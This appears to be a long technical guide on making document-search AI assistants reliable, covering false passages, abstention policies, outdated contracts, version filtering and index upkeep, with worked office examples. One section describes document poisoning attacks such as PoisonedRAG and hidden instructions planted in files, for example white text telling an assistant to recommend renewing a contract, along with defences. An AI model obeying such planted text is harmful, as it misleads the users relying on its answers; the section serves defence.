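1. The prompt tells the model to use only the passages, and doesn't mention abstaining.
2. The prompt adds that the model should abstain if the passages don't contain enough information.
3. The prompt asks the model to reason about whether the passages are sufficient before it decides.
4. The model answers under policy 2 and then again without any passages. If the two answers conflict, the system abstains.
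5. The system also gets an answer without passages, but uses a separate model to check whether any passage contradicts it.

These are the averages over the three models and two question sets:

| Policy | Questions answered, misleading passage | Questions answered, good passages | Right answers withheld, good passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| 2. Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
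| 3. Reasoning first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| 4. Comparison with the unaided answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| 5. Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column counts only questions that the model had answered correctly under policy 2, which is why policy 2 scores 0%.

Models instructed to abstain almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the time when the prompt included one false passage. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false name, date or number, about 3% were right, and the rest contained some other mistake.

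The results differed widely between the question sets. With the instruction, the models answered 43% to 74% of the misleading prompts from Natural Questions but only 14% to 28% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing one fact in HotpotQA breaks the chain of facts that leads to the answer, and that models may detect the inconsistency. A simpler possible explanation is that the models declined because half the evidence was missing. A HotpotQA question normally needs two passages, and the misleading prompt contains only one gold passage, the edited one, so a model could decline without detecting the false fact.

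Most questions to an office assistant need only one passage, so the Natural Questions figures are the better guide. Phi-4-mini had the lowest of these, 43%, but it declined many questions even when the evidence was good. For each of the three models, a false passage prompted an answer roughly 77% to 83% as often as a good one did.

### Why "is this enough?" can't detect "is this true?"

The instruction is to abstain when the passages don't contain enough information to answer, but the edited passage does. Under the previous section's definition, context is sufficient if it makes some answer plausible, and "Anne Archer" is as plausible an answer to "Who sang this song?" as "Tami Lynn".

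Reasoning about whether the evidence was sufficient therefore helped very little. The share of misleading prompts that the models answered fell by about four percentage points, but the models also withheld 5.3% of the right answers when the evidence was good. A person who knew nothing about the song and read the same five passages would probably also name Anne Archer. Other sufficiency checks, such as IBM's answerability adapter, have the same weakness.

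Detecting a false passage requires something to compare it with, such as the model's memory, a second document or the original page. Policies 4 and 5 use the model's memory.

### What the two cross-checks cost

Under policy 4, the system makes its decision in this order:

1. If the model abstains with the passages, the system abstains.
2. If the model abstains without passages, or reports a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer from the passages.
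3. If both answers exist, the system measures how many words they share. It keeps the answer from the passages if the overlap is at least 0.8, and otherwise abstains.

The overlap measure is F1. For "March 2017" and "16 March 2017", two words match, which is all of the shorter answer and two thirds of the longer one. F1 is 2 × (1 × 0.67) / (1 + 0.67) = 0.8, so the answer just passes. For "United States" and "United States of America", F1 is 0.67, so the system abstains even though both answers name the same country. A looser limit gives a better trade-off. At 0.2, the models answered 46.3% of the questions with good passages instead of 33.4%, while the share of misleading prompts they answered rose only from 13.3% to 16.9%.

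Policy 5 replaces this word count with an entailment model, a small model that predicts whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. It compares each passage with a statement that gives the unaided answer as the answer to the question. The system abstains if any passage contradicts that statement. This avoids some false alarms caused by wording.

Suppose an office asks 1,000 questions, and 20 of them bring up a false passage. At Setiawan's rates, the system would give about this many answers:

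| Policy | Answers to the 20 questions with a false passage | Answers to the 980 questions with good passages |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain | 8 | 777 |
| Comparison with the unaided answer | 3 | 327 |
| Contradiction check | 3 | 536 |

The comparison prevents five or six bad answers but also removes 450 answers based on good evidence, about 80 for every bad one prevented. The contradiction check removes 241 such answers, or about 44 for every bad one prevented. Some of the removed answers would have been wrong anyway, so the real loss is smaller, but few offices would accept it.

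The contradiction check also loses much of its advantage when the search returns some distracting passages (hard negatives), as most searches do. When two of the five passages were hard negatives, the check withheld 51.4% of the answers the model could otherwise get right, compared with 55.7% for the comparison policy. Setiawan presents both policies as ways to diagnose the problem and doesn't recommend either for use.

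### When the model's memory is weak or shares the error

Both checks use the model's unaided answer as evidence of whether a passage is true, but the models got only 12.0% of these questions right from memory. When they did answer without passages, they reported an average confidence of about 91 out of 100, so the cut-off of 50 removed almost none of those answers. A true passage therefore often conflicted with a confident but wrong answer from memory, and the system discarded a good answer.

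The comparison does nothing when the model declines to answer from memory. Phi-4-mini nearly always declined on HotpotQA, so the comparison cut its rate of answers to misleading prompts only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

The worst case is when the model's memory contains the same mistake as the passage. Suppose an office's waste collection contract requires 90 days' notice, but somebody typed 30 into the summary. A model that has never seen the contract may guess 30 days because that is a common notice period. Because the guess matches the summary, the system accepts the wrong answer as confirmed. In Setiawan's test, Llama answered 15 of the 202 misleading prompts from Natural Questions despite the contradiction check. None of the 15 answers was right, and two thirds repeated the false name, date or number.

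Setiawan also tested the contradiction check using the true answer for comparison instead of Llama's guess. On Natural Questions with good passages, the share of right answers that the system withheld fell from 30.5% to 1.1%. Llama answered 6.9% of the misleading prompts, about the same as before. With distracting passages in the prompt, the check still withheld 58.3% of the right answers, possibly because the entailment model mistook passages on the same topic for contradictions. No real system has the true answer, but an office may have something close to it, such as a separately kept register of contracts.

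### How often the documents are right

A model's memory is more reliable on some subjects than on others, and some collections need more checking than others. Suppose 95% of a collection's passages are true, the model's memory is right 20% of the time, and errors in the two are independent. The passage is right and the memory wrong in 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of cases, while the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%, so the system should follow the passage when the two conflict. If only half the passages are true and the memory is right 90% of the time, the passage alone is right in 5% of cases and the memory alone in 45%, so the system should follow the memory.

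Pham Van and Tran turned this into a general result. They scored a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. If π is the share of passages that are right, any fixed rule for choosing between passage and memory has the average score

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

where S(1) is its score when all the passages are right and S(0) its score when they are all wrong. This is a straight line, and a rule that does well at one end usually does badly at the other. A system that knows π can switch to whichever rule is best for that collection.

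The system can't work out π from the size of the conflict. A method called AdaCAD gives the passages more weight the more they change the model's prediction. In Pham Van and Tran's tests with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored higher than any other method when the retrieved facts were right. In 267 cases where the facts were wrong and the model knew the answer by itself, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for simply asking the model to answer. The extra weight was about the same whether the model's own answer was right or wrong.

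Their own system lets the user set π. It first prompts the model six times for facts about the question and gives more weight to those that recur. With Llama, it scored 35.0 points out of 100, compared with 27.5 for the best alternative. But the gain disappeared when the model had little relevant knowledge. On questions about housing law, a larger model scored 2.0 with the system and 11.4 without it.

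An office's private documents are an extreme case of this. The model knows nothing about the cleaning contract, so its memory can only agree by luck or raise a false alarm. The result means that somebody has to estimate π from outside the model, and the audit gives a rough figure. If a person compares the passages behind 60 answers with the original documents and finds no errors, up to about 5% of such passages could still be false.

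### What artificial errors leave out

A program produced Setiawan's false passages, and some are easy to spot. In a sample of 200, 13% were broken, including one that named a brewery as the Republic of Indonesia's opponent in a war. The broken passages make the models look slightly more cautious than they are. Averaged over all five policies, the models answered 33.0% of all the misleading prompts, and 34.1% of those left in the sample after the broken ones were removed.

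A misread digit or a mistake in a memo may be harder to detect than a swapped name, because the surrounding text is still consistent with it. But the prompts contained one false passage and no true one, whereas an office folder often holds a second document with the right figure, which gives the model or the user a chance to notice the error.

The questions were in English and had short answers, so the results are weak evidence about replies that explain a whole procedure. Other languages may be riskier. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested models on conflicting evidence in two languages and reports the lowest accuracy where the model's memory was wrong in both. The three models in Setiawan's test also date from 2024 and early 2025. Jeripity Venkata's results give little reason to expect newer models to be more sceptical, though that study didn't give them the option to abstain.

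A test with private facts is closer to office use. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about invented companies from an existing benchmark, DRBench, so no model could answer them from memory. Each prompt had one correct document, mixed with false, outdated and irrelevant ones. With five documents, Qwen3.5-2B answered 11.4% of the questions correctly and Qwen3.5-9B answered 17.8%. With ten documents, the scores fell to 7.4% and 10.6%.

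A model that picked one of the five documents at random and read it perfectly would score 20%. The models scored lower, which suggests either that they tended to pick the wrong documents or that the grading was too strict. An AI model graded the answers, and Li and colleagues didn't check its grades against human ones. The prompts also left out the documents' dates and file types, which would have helped. The scores are therefore too uncertain to use as a forecast, but their drop from five documents to ten is a good reason not to fill the prompt with every document that mentions the topic.

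### When the passages disagree with each other

If the prompt contains both clause 14 with 30 days and a memo with 80, the disagreement is evidence that something is wrong, but a small model may not use that evidence well. Xie and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B one passage that agreed with its memory and one that didn't. Its answer matched its memory 33% of the time when the agreeing passage came first and 83% when it came last, so the model was mostly following the later passage. ChatGPT slightly favoured the first passage, and the order made little difference to GPT-4.

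The number of passages supporting each answer also matters. Llama 2 kept to its own answer 35% of the time when one of three passages agreed with its memory, and 84% of the time when two did. An older study, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), found the same pattern. As the share of altered passages rose from a quarter to three quarters, the share of answers that matched the false name rose from 9.5% to 48.8%.

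Following the majority makes sense only if the documents are independent. Suppose two employees each read the signed contract and type the notice period into separate files, and each has a 2% chance of making a mistake. The chance that both are wrong is 0.04%. If the second employee instead copies the figure from the first file, the chance that both are wrong rises to 2%. The model receives two agreeing passages in both cases.

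Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on conflicts between sources of different kinds. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, which is sensible. But repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough to reverse the preference. In an office, a model could likewise choose a wrong figure over the correct one in the contract if the wrong figure had spread from one memo into the minutes, a presentation and a handover note.

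The content hashes described earlier make exact duplicates easy to remove, but a reworded copy has a different hash. For the few figures that matter most, someone can record which document each figure came from. The system can then count the contract and everything copied from it as one source.

### Showing the disagreement to the user

Models can hide the conflict when they combine conflicting passages in free text. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) sorts these failures into types, with examples from climate questions. One model gave only one of two conflicting figures. Another turned temperature rises of 0.45 °C and 0.8 °C into a range "between 0.45 to 0.8". A third invented an explanation, in which the temperature rose by 0.45 °C until 1945 and by 0.8 °C afterwards. In an office, merging notice periods of 30 and 80 days into a range would give "between 30 and 80 days' notice", which no document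 supports.

When passages disagree, the right response depends on the reason. According to *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), the reply should combine different answers if both are correct, for instance because the question is ambiguous. It should describe each side neutrally if the passages express opposing opinions, prefer the newer passage if the older one is out of date, and leave out a passage that is wrong.

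Recognising which case applies is hard even for large models. For *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took 96 questions whose search results agreed and planted a wrong answer in one result per question. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial model, recognised misinformation in 52.1% of the altered sets of results and wrongly reported it in 3.1% of the originals. At those rates, 1,000 such questions, 20 of them with a false source, would produce about 10 correct warnings and 30 false alarms. Khatri and colleagues didn't test any small local models.

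Labelling the type of conflict for the model that writes the answer may help. With experts' labels for each question, 95.3% of the answers handled the conflict properly, up from 87.9% without labels. With labels predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure was 91.6%. But the predicted labels made no improvement when a second AI judge marked the same answers, so a local system can't count on a gain from this step.

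A simpler design doesn't ask the model to explain the conflict at all. The system asks the generator the same question once for each passage, with only that passage in the prompt, and requests just the figure. The program then compares the figures. If they differ, it writes the reply itself:

"The documents disagree. Clause 14 of the signed contract gives 30 days (1). The facilities memo of 3 March gives 80 days (2)."

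This takes a separate run for each passage, but the prompts and answers are short. Passage order has no effect, and a copied figure gets no extra influence unless the program takes a vote. The user sees both sources and can open the contract. Pham Van and Tran use a related format, in which the reply gives the answer from the documents, the model's answer from its training, and whether the two agree. For private documents, it is best to leave out the answer from training.

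The comparison works only if the search finds both documents. A builder can test this by changing one number in a copy of a key passage, adding the copy to a test collection, and asking about that number in several ways. If the original is often missing from the results, the system needs to retrieve more passages for that kind of question, or look up the contract directly.

### Planted documents and hidden instructions

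Someone who plants a false document can word it to rank high and read convincingly. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that Setiawan cites, added five specially written passages to a collection for each target question and succeeded more than 90% of the time on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Another study that Setiawan cites found that telling a model to be sceptical helped against such attacks, but mainly when the model was good at reasoning, which makes it a poor defence for a small model.

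A passage can also contain hidden instructions. The generator receives the builder's instructions, the passages and the question as one sequence of tokens, so an instruction in a supplier's brochure to recommend renewing the contract can affect the reply much as the builder's instructions do. It might be in white letters on a white page or in a document's comments. A person reading the file wouldn't see it, but the extraction software may copy it.

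Builders can clearly mark the passages as quoted material and tell the model not to follow instructions inside them. This is worth doing but may fail, because it is only another instruction to the same model. Comparing the extracted text with OCR of the page as displayed can expose hidden text, since white letters on a white page show up only in the extracted version. An assistant that can only display text is also safer, because one that can send emails or change files may carry out a hidden instruction before anyone has read the reply.

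The more dependable protection is to control who can add documents. In many offices, the indexed folder is a shared drive that every employee can write to, and some programs save email attachments there automatically. Anyone who can email the office an invoice can then add text to the index. It is safer to have new files arrive in a separate folder that the system doesn't index, and to have a named person open each file before moving it to the indexed folder. The system can also store a hash of each approved file and stop using any file that changes without approval.

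An allow-list specifies which sources the system may use for which questions. For notice periods, the system might search only the folder of signed contracts. A brochure, a forwarded email or a planted memo could still be available for other questions, but couldn't supply a notice period. The program must apply the list before it searches. If it filters the results afterwards, unapproved passages can fill the top places, leaving no results once they are removed.

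An allow-list doesn't catch accidental errors, because the badly scanned contract is in the approved folder too. Before acting on an answer that would have serious consequences if wrong, somebody should confirm it with a source that doesn't depend on the same file, such as the paper contract or the supplier. If they confirm by phone, they shouldn't take the number from the document, since whoever planted a false notice period could have changed the phone number too.

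## When a passage is out of date

An out-of-date passage was usually true when somebody wrote it. Clause 14 of the office's old cleaning contract required 30 days' notice until 31 March 2026, and the contract that replaced it requires 60. Whether clause 14 still applies depends on today's date and on the newer contract.

### Old, expired, superseded, or left behind in the index

Age alone doesn't make a document out of date. Four situations can look alike to a user but need different responses:

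| Situation | Example | Proper response |
|---|---|---|
| Old but in force | A lease from 2011 that runs until 2031 | Use it as usual |
| Expired, with no replacement | A price list that was valid until December 2025 | Tell the user that it has expired |
| Superseded | The contract with 30 days' notice | Use the new contract, and keep the old one for questions about the past |
| Index behind the folder | Someone deleted or replaced a file, but the search database still holds its passages | Update the index |

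Re-indexing a folder that still holds a superseded contract only indexes the old file again. Careful dating doesn't help if the new file never reaches the index. If nobody put the new contract in the folder, only an end date on the old one can show that something is missing.

### Why search can't tell two versions apart

Suppose the firm's expenses policy used to read "Staff must submit claims within 30 days" and now reads "Staff must submit claims within 60 days". Someone asks, "How long do I have to submit a claim?" The question contains neither number, so BM25 scores both versions the same, as with the misread clause 14, and the small difference between their embeddings doesn't indicate which one is current. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) uses a change from 30 to 60 days to make the same point.

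When a new passage arrives, its similarity to a stored one can't show whether it changes a fact or restates it. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) measured similarity on labelled pairs of statements. Those that contradicted the original had an average cosine similarity to it of 0.81, and those that repeated or reworded it had 0.80. Changing a port number from 8000 to 8080, for example, is a smaller edit than rephrasing the sentence.

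Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured how often search returns outdated text. They compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia from 2024, had a language model write questions about facts that had changed, and put both old and new versions of the articles into a search engine. The top five results included an outdated version for 88.4% of the questions and a current one for 87.1%.

### How often an outdated document overturns a right answer

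In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested whether a model that already knows the current answer resists an outdated document. They used 317 documented reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For each one they had a question, the current answer, the old answer, and a document supporting each answer. Each document was a single line with a year and a recommendation.

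They first asked each question without a document and kept only those that the model answered correctly. Then they asked again with the outdated document in the prompt. Their measure, which they call poisoning, is

P = right answers lost with the outdated document / right answers without a document

The main results for small models cover medical questions only:

| Prompt with the outdated document | Llama 3.1 8B (53 questions) | Qwen2.5-7B (51 questions) |
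|---|---|---|
| No instruction to trust it | 30% | 37% |
| No instruction, but labelled "most current" | 34% | 61% |
| Instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |
| Both the label and the instruction | 66% | 76% |

The instruction was to follow the dated documentation if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. Without the label, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none. Builders of document assistants often include a similar rule because they want answers from the documents, not the model's memory, so the higher figures are probably the better guide for them.

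With both the label and the instruction, the same two models lost between 20% and 62% of their right answers in the other three fields. Larger models weren't reliably safer. Llama 3.1 70B had both the lowest loss rate of the four models in that comparison, 17% on software, and the highest, 91% on medicine. GPT-5.5, a large commercial model, lost 74 of 83 right answers on medical questions.

Current documents had the opposite effect. On the 87 medical questions, Ahmed and colleagues gave the current document to six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model then correctly answered 97% to 100% of the questions it had got wrong without it, including 32 of 33 for Llama 3.1 8B and 35 of 36 for Qwen2.5-7B.

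For an office, this result may matter more than the poisoning rates. A model can't answer questions about the office's cleaning contract without the documents, and on questions the tested models couldn't answer alone, they gave the document's answer nearly every time. If the expired clause 14 is the only relevant passage, the model will probably answer "30 days" almost as reliably as when the clause was in force.

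Asking the model whether a document is out of date doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, the two small models received the document's date and the current date and had to label each recommendation current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated documents superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen labelled 76 of the outdated ones uncertain. Documents that a model had labelled superseded or uncertain often still misled it. They turned 35 of Llama's 53 right answers wrong, and 36 of Qwen's 49.

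### The same document before and after it lapsed

To separate the effect of time from the content of the document, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date of the question. They used 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old guidance had stopped applying. In the office's case, the model would receive the old clause 14 twice, once with 10 February 2026 as today's date and once with 10 June, and would choose between 30 and 60 days. The measure is

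G = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has lapsed

A model that ignores the date scores 0, and one that always switches at the right time scores 100 points.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
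| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The low scores with dates alone are understandable, because a document's year and today's date don't show whether the rule changed in between. A careful person who didn't know the subject couldn't have known to switch either. When the expiry date is given, the model only has to compare two dates. The 70B and 72B models did this almost perfectly, but the 7B and 8B models still scored below 50.

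The same comparison takes one line of ordinary code:

use the passage if: first day in force ≤ date of the question ≤ last day in force

A small system should filter out passages that are no longer valid so that the model never reads them. This filter, like an allow-list, has to run before the search.

### Both versions in the prompt

Some builders may prefer to include both versions and let the model choose the newer one. Ouyang and colleagues tested this under favourable conditions. The prompt gave today's date and the date when each passage was last modified, and it told the model to prefer the most current information. These are the results with three passages, sorted by relevance:

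| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One current, two distracting | 89% right, 5% wrong | 77% right, 4% wrong |
| One current, one outdated, one distracting | 67% right, 19% wrong | 54% right, 20% wrong |

The models expressed uncertainty in the remaining cases. Replacing one distracting passage with an outdated one made wrong answers about four or five times as common, even though the current passage was still included.

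Sorting the passages by date isn't a general solution, because the best order depends on the model. Qwen answered 64% of these questions correctly with the newest passage last, compared with 41% when it came first. Llama did better with the newest passage first, answering 70% correctly, compared with 62% when it came last.

Removing the old version works better. Yadav gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model pairs of facts that differed in one value, such as a setting before and after a change. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time. This fell to 0% to 3% when a system made by Yadav's company had already retired the old fact. The four tests had only 20 to 30 pairs each, all from simple templates.

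Yadav's system reduces each fact to a subject, a relation and a value, such as "cleaning contract", "notice period" and "30 days". If a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system retires the old one. In the tests, only the order of arrival showed which fact was newer. An office that scans its old contracts after its new ones would therefore need to enter the dates, or the system could retire the current terms.

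### Why "newest first" is only an approximation

Many collections have publication dates but no validity dates, so ranking newer passages higher is the obvious substitute. Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker with the score

s = 0.5 × cosine similarity + 0.5 × r + 0.1 × I

where r is the document's year on a scale from 0 for the oldest in the index to 1 for the newest, and I is 1 if the text explicitly mentions that it replaces something. Each question had one current document and two outdated ones in the index.

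With correct dates, the reranker reduced the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. Qwen's rate fell from 64.0% to 54.0% in law and from 60.9% to 56.3% in medicine, though the improvement in medicine could be due to chance. Without dates, three of the four rates fell by 1 to 4 points and the other rose slightly. With incorrect dates, the reranker never chose the current document in any field.

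The gain may be modest partly because of how the score scales the years. If an index covers 20 years, two versions three years apart differ by only 0.075 in the date part of the score, and a difference of 0.15 in cosine similarity can cancel that. In an earlier, idealised experiment with correct dates, a simple recency rule cut poisoning from 16 of 66 answers to none for GPT-4o, and from 27 of 77 to none for Claude.

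Giving more weight to dates also lowers the ranking of useful documents, because many old ones are still valid. When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine rank older articles lower, the share of questions with an outdated version in the top five results fell from 88.4% to 49.5%, but the share with a current version also fell, from 87.1% to 70.2%.

*FRESCO* (An, Lee et al., 2026) reports a similar trade-off for rerankers. Adding a recency score raised ranking quality from 62.4 to 77.8 out of 100 on questions about changing facts, but lowered it from 60.9 to 40.3 on questions where time didn't matter. The timestamps for the second set of questions were random, so the loss is larger than it would be in most real collections. Giving the reranker carefully worded instructions worked better, scoring 79.2 and 59.4 respectively, but this reranker has 8 billion parameters, as many as the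 largest generators considered here.

Showing timestamps to a reranker doesn't seem to be enough to stop it from ranking outdated passages above the right one. An and colleagues tested 19 rerankers that received the date of the question and of every passage. Between 84% and 98% of the wrong passages that they ranked above the right one were outdated, though the share would be high anyway if most of the wrong candidates were outdated.

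Xu's system shows how a recency formula can go wrong for a contract. A passage outside its validity period gets a time score of 0.05, and one inside it gets

2^(−age in days / 30)

The recency score halves every 30 days, so after about 130 days a valid passage scores lower than an expired one. In Xu's artificial test on policies that changed every few months, a simpler mix of similarity and recency still cut outdated results from 35.0% to 6.7%. The same formula would need a longer half-life to be useful for a lease from 2011.

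A publication date can also mislead when the document is new. Suppose the firm signed the renewed cleaning contract on 3 March 2026, but it took effect on 1 April. Someone asking on 15 March about the notice period would need the answer from the old contract, but a recency ranking would favour the new one.

### Retrieving the right version

The evidence for explicit version filters is stronger, although it comes from larger models. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) uses 869 questions built from 882 versions of software documents and change logs. One question asks for the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of a program. The setting first appeared in version 2.1, so the right answer is that version 2.0 doesn't have it. Ordinary search ranked the pages for later versions higher.

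The team compared ordinary retrieval with a system that labels each passage with its document and version, identifies which version the question is about, and searches only that version. The system also stores a description of what changed between versions. Four language models answered 34% to 58% of the questions correctly with ordinary retrieval and 84% to 94% with the full system.

Most of the gain comes from a simple filter. With GPT-5.4 mini, ordinary retrieval scored 40.5%, while filtering by document and version labels scored 85.5%. Storing the versions in a graph database instead made no significant difference. Adding the descriptions of changes raised the score to 94.4%, mainly because they contain the answers to questions such as "When did this change?", which often can't be answered from any single version. An office can do the same by writing a short passage when it adds a new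 contract to its documents: "On 1 April 2026 the notice period for the cleaning contract changed from 30 to 60 days."

The approach also worked on 547 questions about five amended UK laws, where ordinary retrieval scored 21% to 26% and the full system scored 68% to 75%. But these tests didn't include small local models, which may be worse at working out which version a question is about. An office assistant can avoid that step by using today's date unless the user picks another from a calendar.

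The evidence from small models is better for storing dated facts separately. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, asked questions such as which team a basketball player had played for in 2014, using Wikipedia pages that mentioned several teams. Their system extracted entries with a subject, a relation, a value and a date, and gave the model only the matching entries. On questions that the models couldn't answer alone, Llama 3 8B got 83% right with these entries, compared with 63% to 73% with ordinary retrieval. Mistral 7B got 82%, compared with 68% to 72%. A register of contracts with start and end dates would serve the same purpose, and a person could check it.

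Models struggle with questions about the past even when they have the right documents. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine large models on 644 customs documents from Bangladesh, issued between 1969 and 2025. When the question gave a date and the prompt contained the relevant documents, the models answered 52% to 75% correctly. When they had to work out the date from a phrase such as "three years later", they answered 36% to 68% correctly. When the prompt also contained a misleading statement based on the wrong version, the best model scored 27.6%. A program should therefore calculate the date and leave the other versions out of the prompt, and a user shouldn't paste an old clause into the question.

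### A passage record with dates

The source record described earlier can hold the dates and the links between versions. Xu and Yadav use similar fields. For the two versions of the notice clause, the records might be:

| Field | Old clause | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 days' written notice | 60 days' written notice |
| Source | cleaning-contract.pdf, page 6 | cleaning-contract-2026.pdf, page 6 |
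| ID | 3e91a07c | b704e2d9 |
| First day in force | 1 April 2023 | 1 April 2026 |
| Last day in force | 31 March 2026 | Not set |
| Replaces | None | 3e91a07c in cleaning-contract.pdf |
| Replaced by | b704e2d9 in cleaning-contract-2026.pdf | None |
| Entered in the index | 12 May 2025 | 9 April 2026 |
| Next check | None | 1 April 2027 |

The date a passage was added to the index explains past answers. If the assistant answered "30 days" on 5 April, the record shows that the new contract had taken effect but wasn't in the index yet.

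The "replaced by" field needs the file name as well as the ID, because the ID is a hash of the text. Clause 19, which gives the address for notices, may be identical in the old and new contracts and so have the same hash. If the program retired every passage with that hash, it would retire the new contract's clause too.

Records for individual passages also handle partial changes. If a one-page amendment changes only clause 14, the rest of the contract stays in force, and marking the whole file as superseded would remove valid clauses.

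Someone has to enter these dates, at least for the documents that matter. A language model can suggest them, but a person should check them against the document. A file's modification date is a poor substitute, since a 2019 contract scanned today can have today's date. If nobody knows when a document will expire, the person entering the dates can leave the last day blank and add a date for the next check.

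The filter can also leave the user with no answer. If the cleaning contract had expired and nobody had added its replacement, the program could write: "The last cleaning contract on file ended on 31 March 2026. I found no later one."

### Keeping the index in step with the folder

Validity dates can't help if the index contains passages from files that no longer exist. To find these, the program needs a list of every indexed file with its location and a hash of its contents. Comparing that list with the folder reveals four kinds of change:

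- A new file needs indexing.
- A changed file needs new passages, and the program must remove the old ones. If it only adds passages, both versions stay in the search.
- A deleted file needs its passages removed from both the keyword index and the embedding index.
- A file with a new name but the same hash has only moved, so its location needs updating.

When a file changes, it is safer to prepare all the new passages before replacing the old ones in a single step. If the program deletes the old passages and crashes before adding the new ones, the file disappears from the search. Any separate table of contracts or stored answers needs the same update.

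Xu suggests embedding only the passages that an edit affects. In Xu's test this reduced the work by 77%, but the comparison system also re-embedded older versions that hadn't changed, which exaggerates the saving. The saving also depends on how the system splits documents. With fixed-size passages, one extra sentence on page 1 moves every later cut, so almost every passage changes. Splitting at headings usually limits the change to one section.

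An office may not need this refinement. At the speed Cheng and Lai measured on a laptop's ordinary processor, embedding a 40-passage contract takes about 23 seconds. Re-embedding a few changed files overnight is therefore practical, and simpler than tracking individual edits. (A change of embedding model still requires re-indexing everything.)

A local program that reads a folder directly can check it for changes, but one that stores a copy of each uploaded file may keep using that copy after someone edits or deletes the original. Open WebUI's re-indexing skips files attached to a single chat, so an old contract attached in February could still turn up in that chat in June.

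The behaviour can change with settings and updates, so it is worth testing the installed version directly:

1. Create a file with the line "The test word is marigold", index it, and ask for the test word.
2. Change "marigold" to "juniper" in the original file. Wait for the program's normal update, then ask again and look at the retrieved passages as well as the answer.
3. If "marigold" still appears, run the program's re-index command and repeat the question.
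4. Delete the file, wait for the next update, and search for both words.
5. Restart the program and search once more, in case it restores the old passages from a saved copy.
6. Repeat the test with a file attached to a chat.

Each question needs a new chat, except when testing an attachment, because the model may repeat "marigold" from earlier in the conversation even when the index is correct.

Documents are harder to keep current on offline devices. MAM-AI needs no connection after installation, so a nurse's copy can't receive a revised guideline until someone installs an update. Showing the collection's date beside each answer would at least let the nurse see how old the collection is.

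### A maintenance routine

For an office with a few hundred files, one person could follow this routine:

1. When a new contract or policy arrives, enter its dates before indexing it. Find the document it replaces, add the last day and the links, and write a short note on what changed.
2. Every night, have the program compare the folder with the index and report new, changed, deleted and failed files.
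3. Every Monday, check the list of documents that expire within the next 60 days, and ask the people responsible for them whether replacements exist.
4. Every three months, ask about 20 questions whose answers have changed. Ask some about today and some about a past date, and check that the retrieved passages were in force on the date in question.
5. Once a year, check the documents with no end date, starting with those whose errors would cost the most.

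The test questions should include old documents without obvious warnings, like the ones Li and colleagues wrote. Those documents were in the present tense, as if they were current, and had no labels such as "archived". Most were at least several months older than the correct ones, and the old value could be higher or lower than the new one, so a model couldn't find the answer by assuming that numbers always rise.

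If an expired passage still appears in the prompt, its record probably has a missing or wrong date, or the search isn't applying the date filter.

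## Checking answers and finding the stage at fault

A program can compare an answer with the retrieved passages before the user reads it. These checks catch invented quotations, changed numbers and some unsupported claims. To find which part of the system causes the errors, a builder also needs test questions with known answers.

### Matching quotations to the source

The easiest check is a text search for each quotation in the document it cites. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) accepted three kinds of match: an exact copy, a copy that differs only in capitals, symbols or formatting, and a copy with an ellipsis in the middle. The third kind is risky because an ellipsis can hide words that change the meaning. If a contract reads "Either party may not, except for late payment, terminate without notice", the quotation "Either party may … terminate without notice"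 would pass, even though it drops the "not". A builder can avoid this by rejecting quotations with an ellipsis.

Zhang and colleagues gave fourteen models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines, and told them to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. An AI judge then decided whether the quotation supported the whole claim. These are some of the results, as shares of all the claims each model made:

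| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 55.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% |

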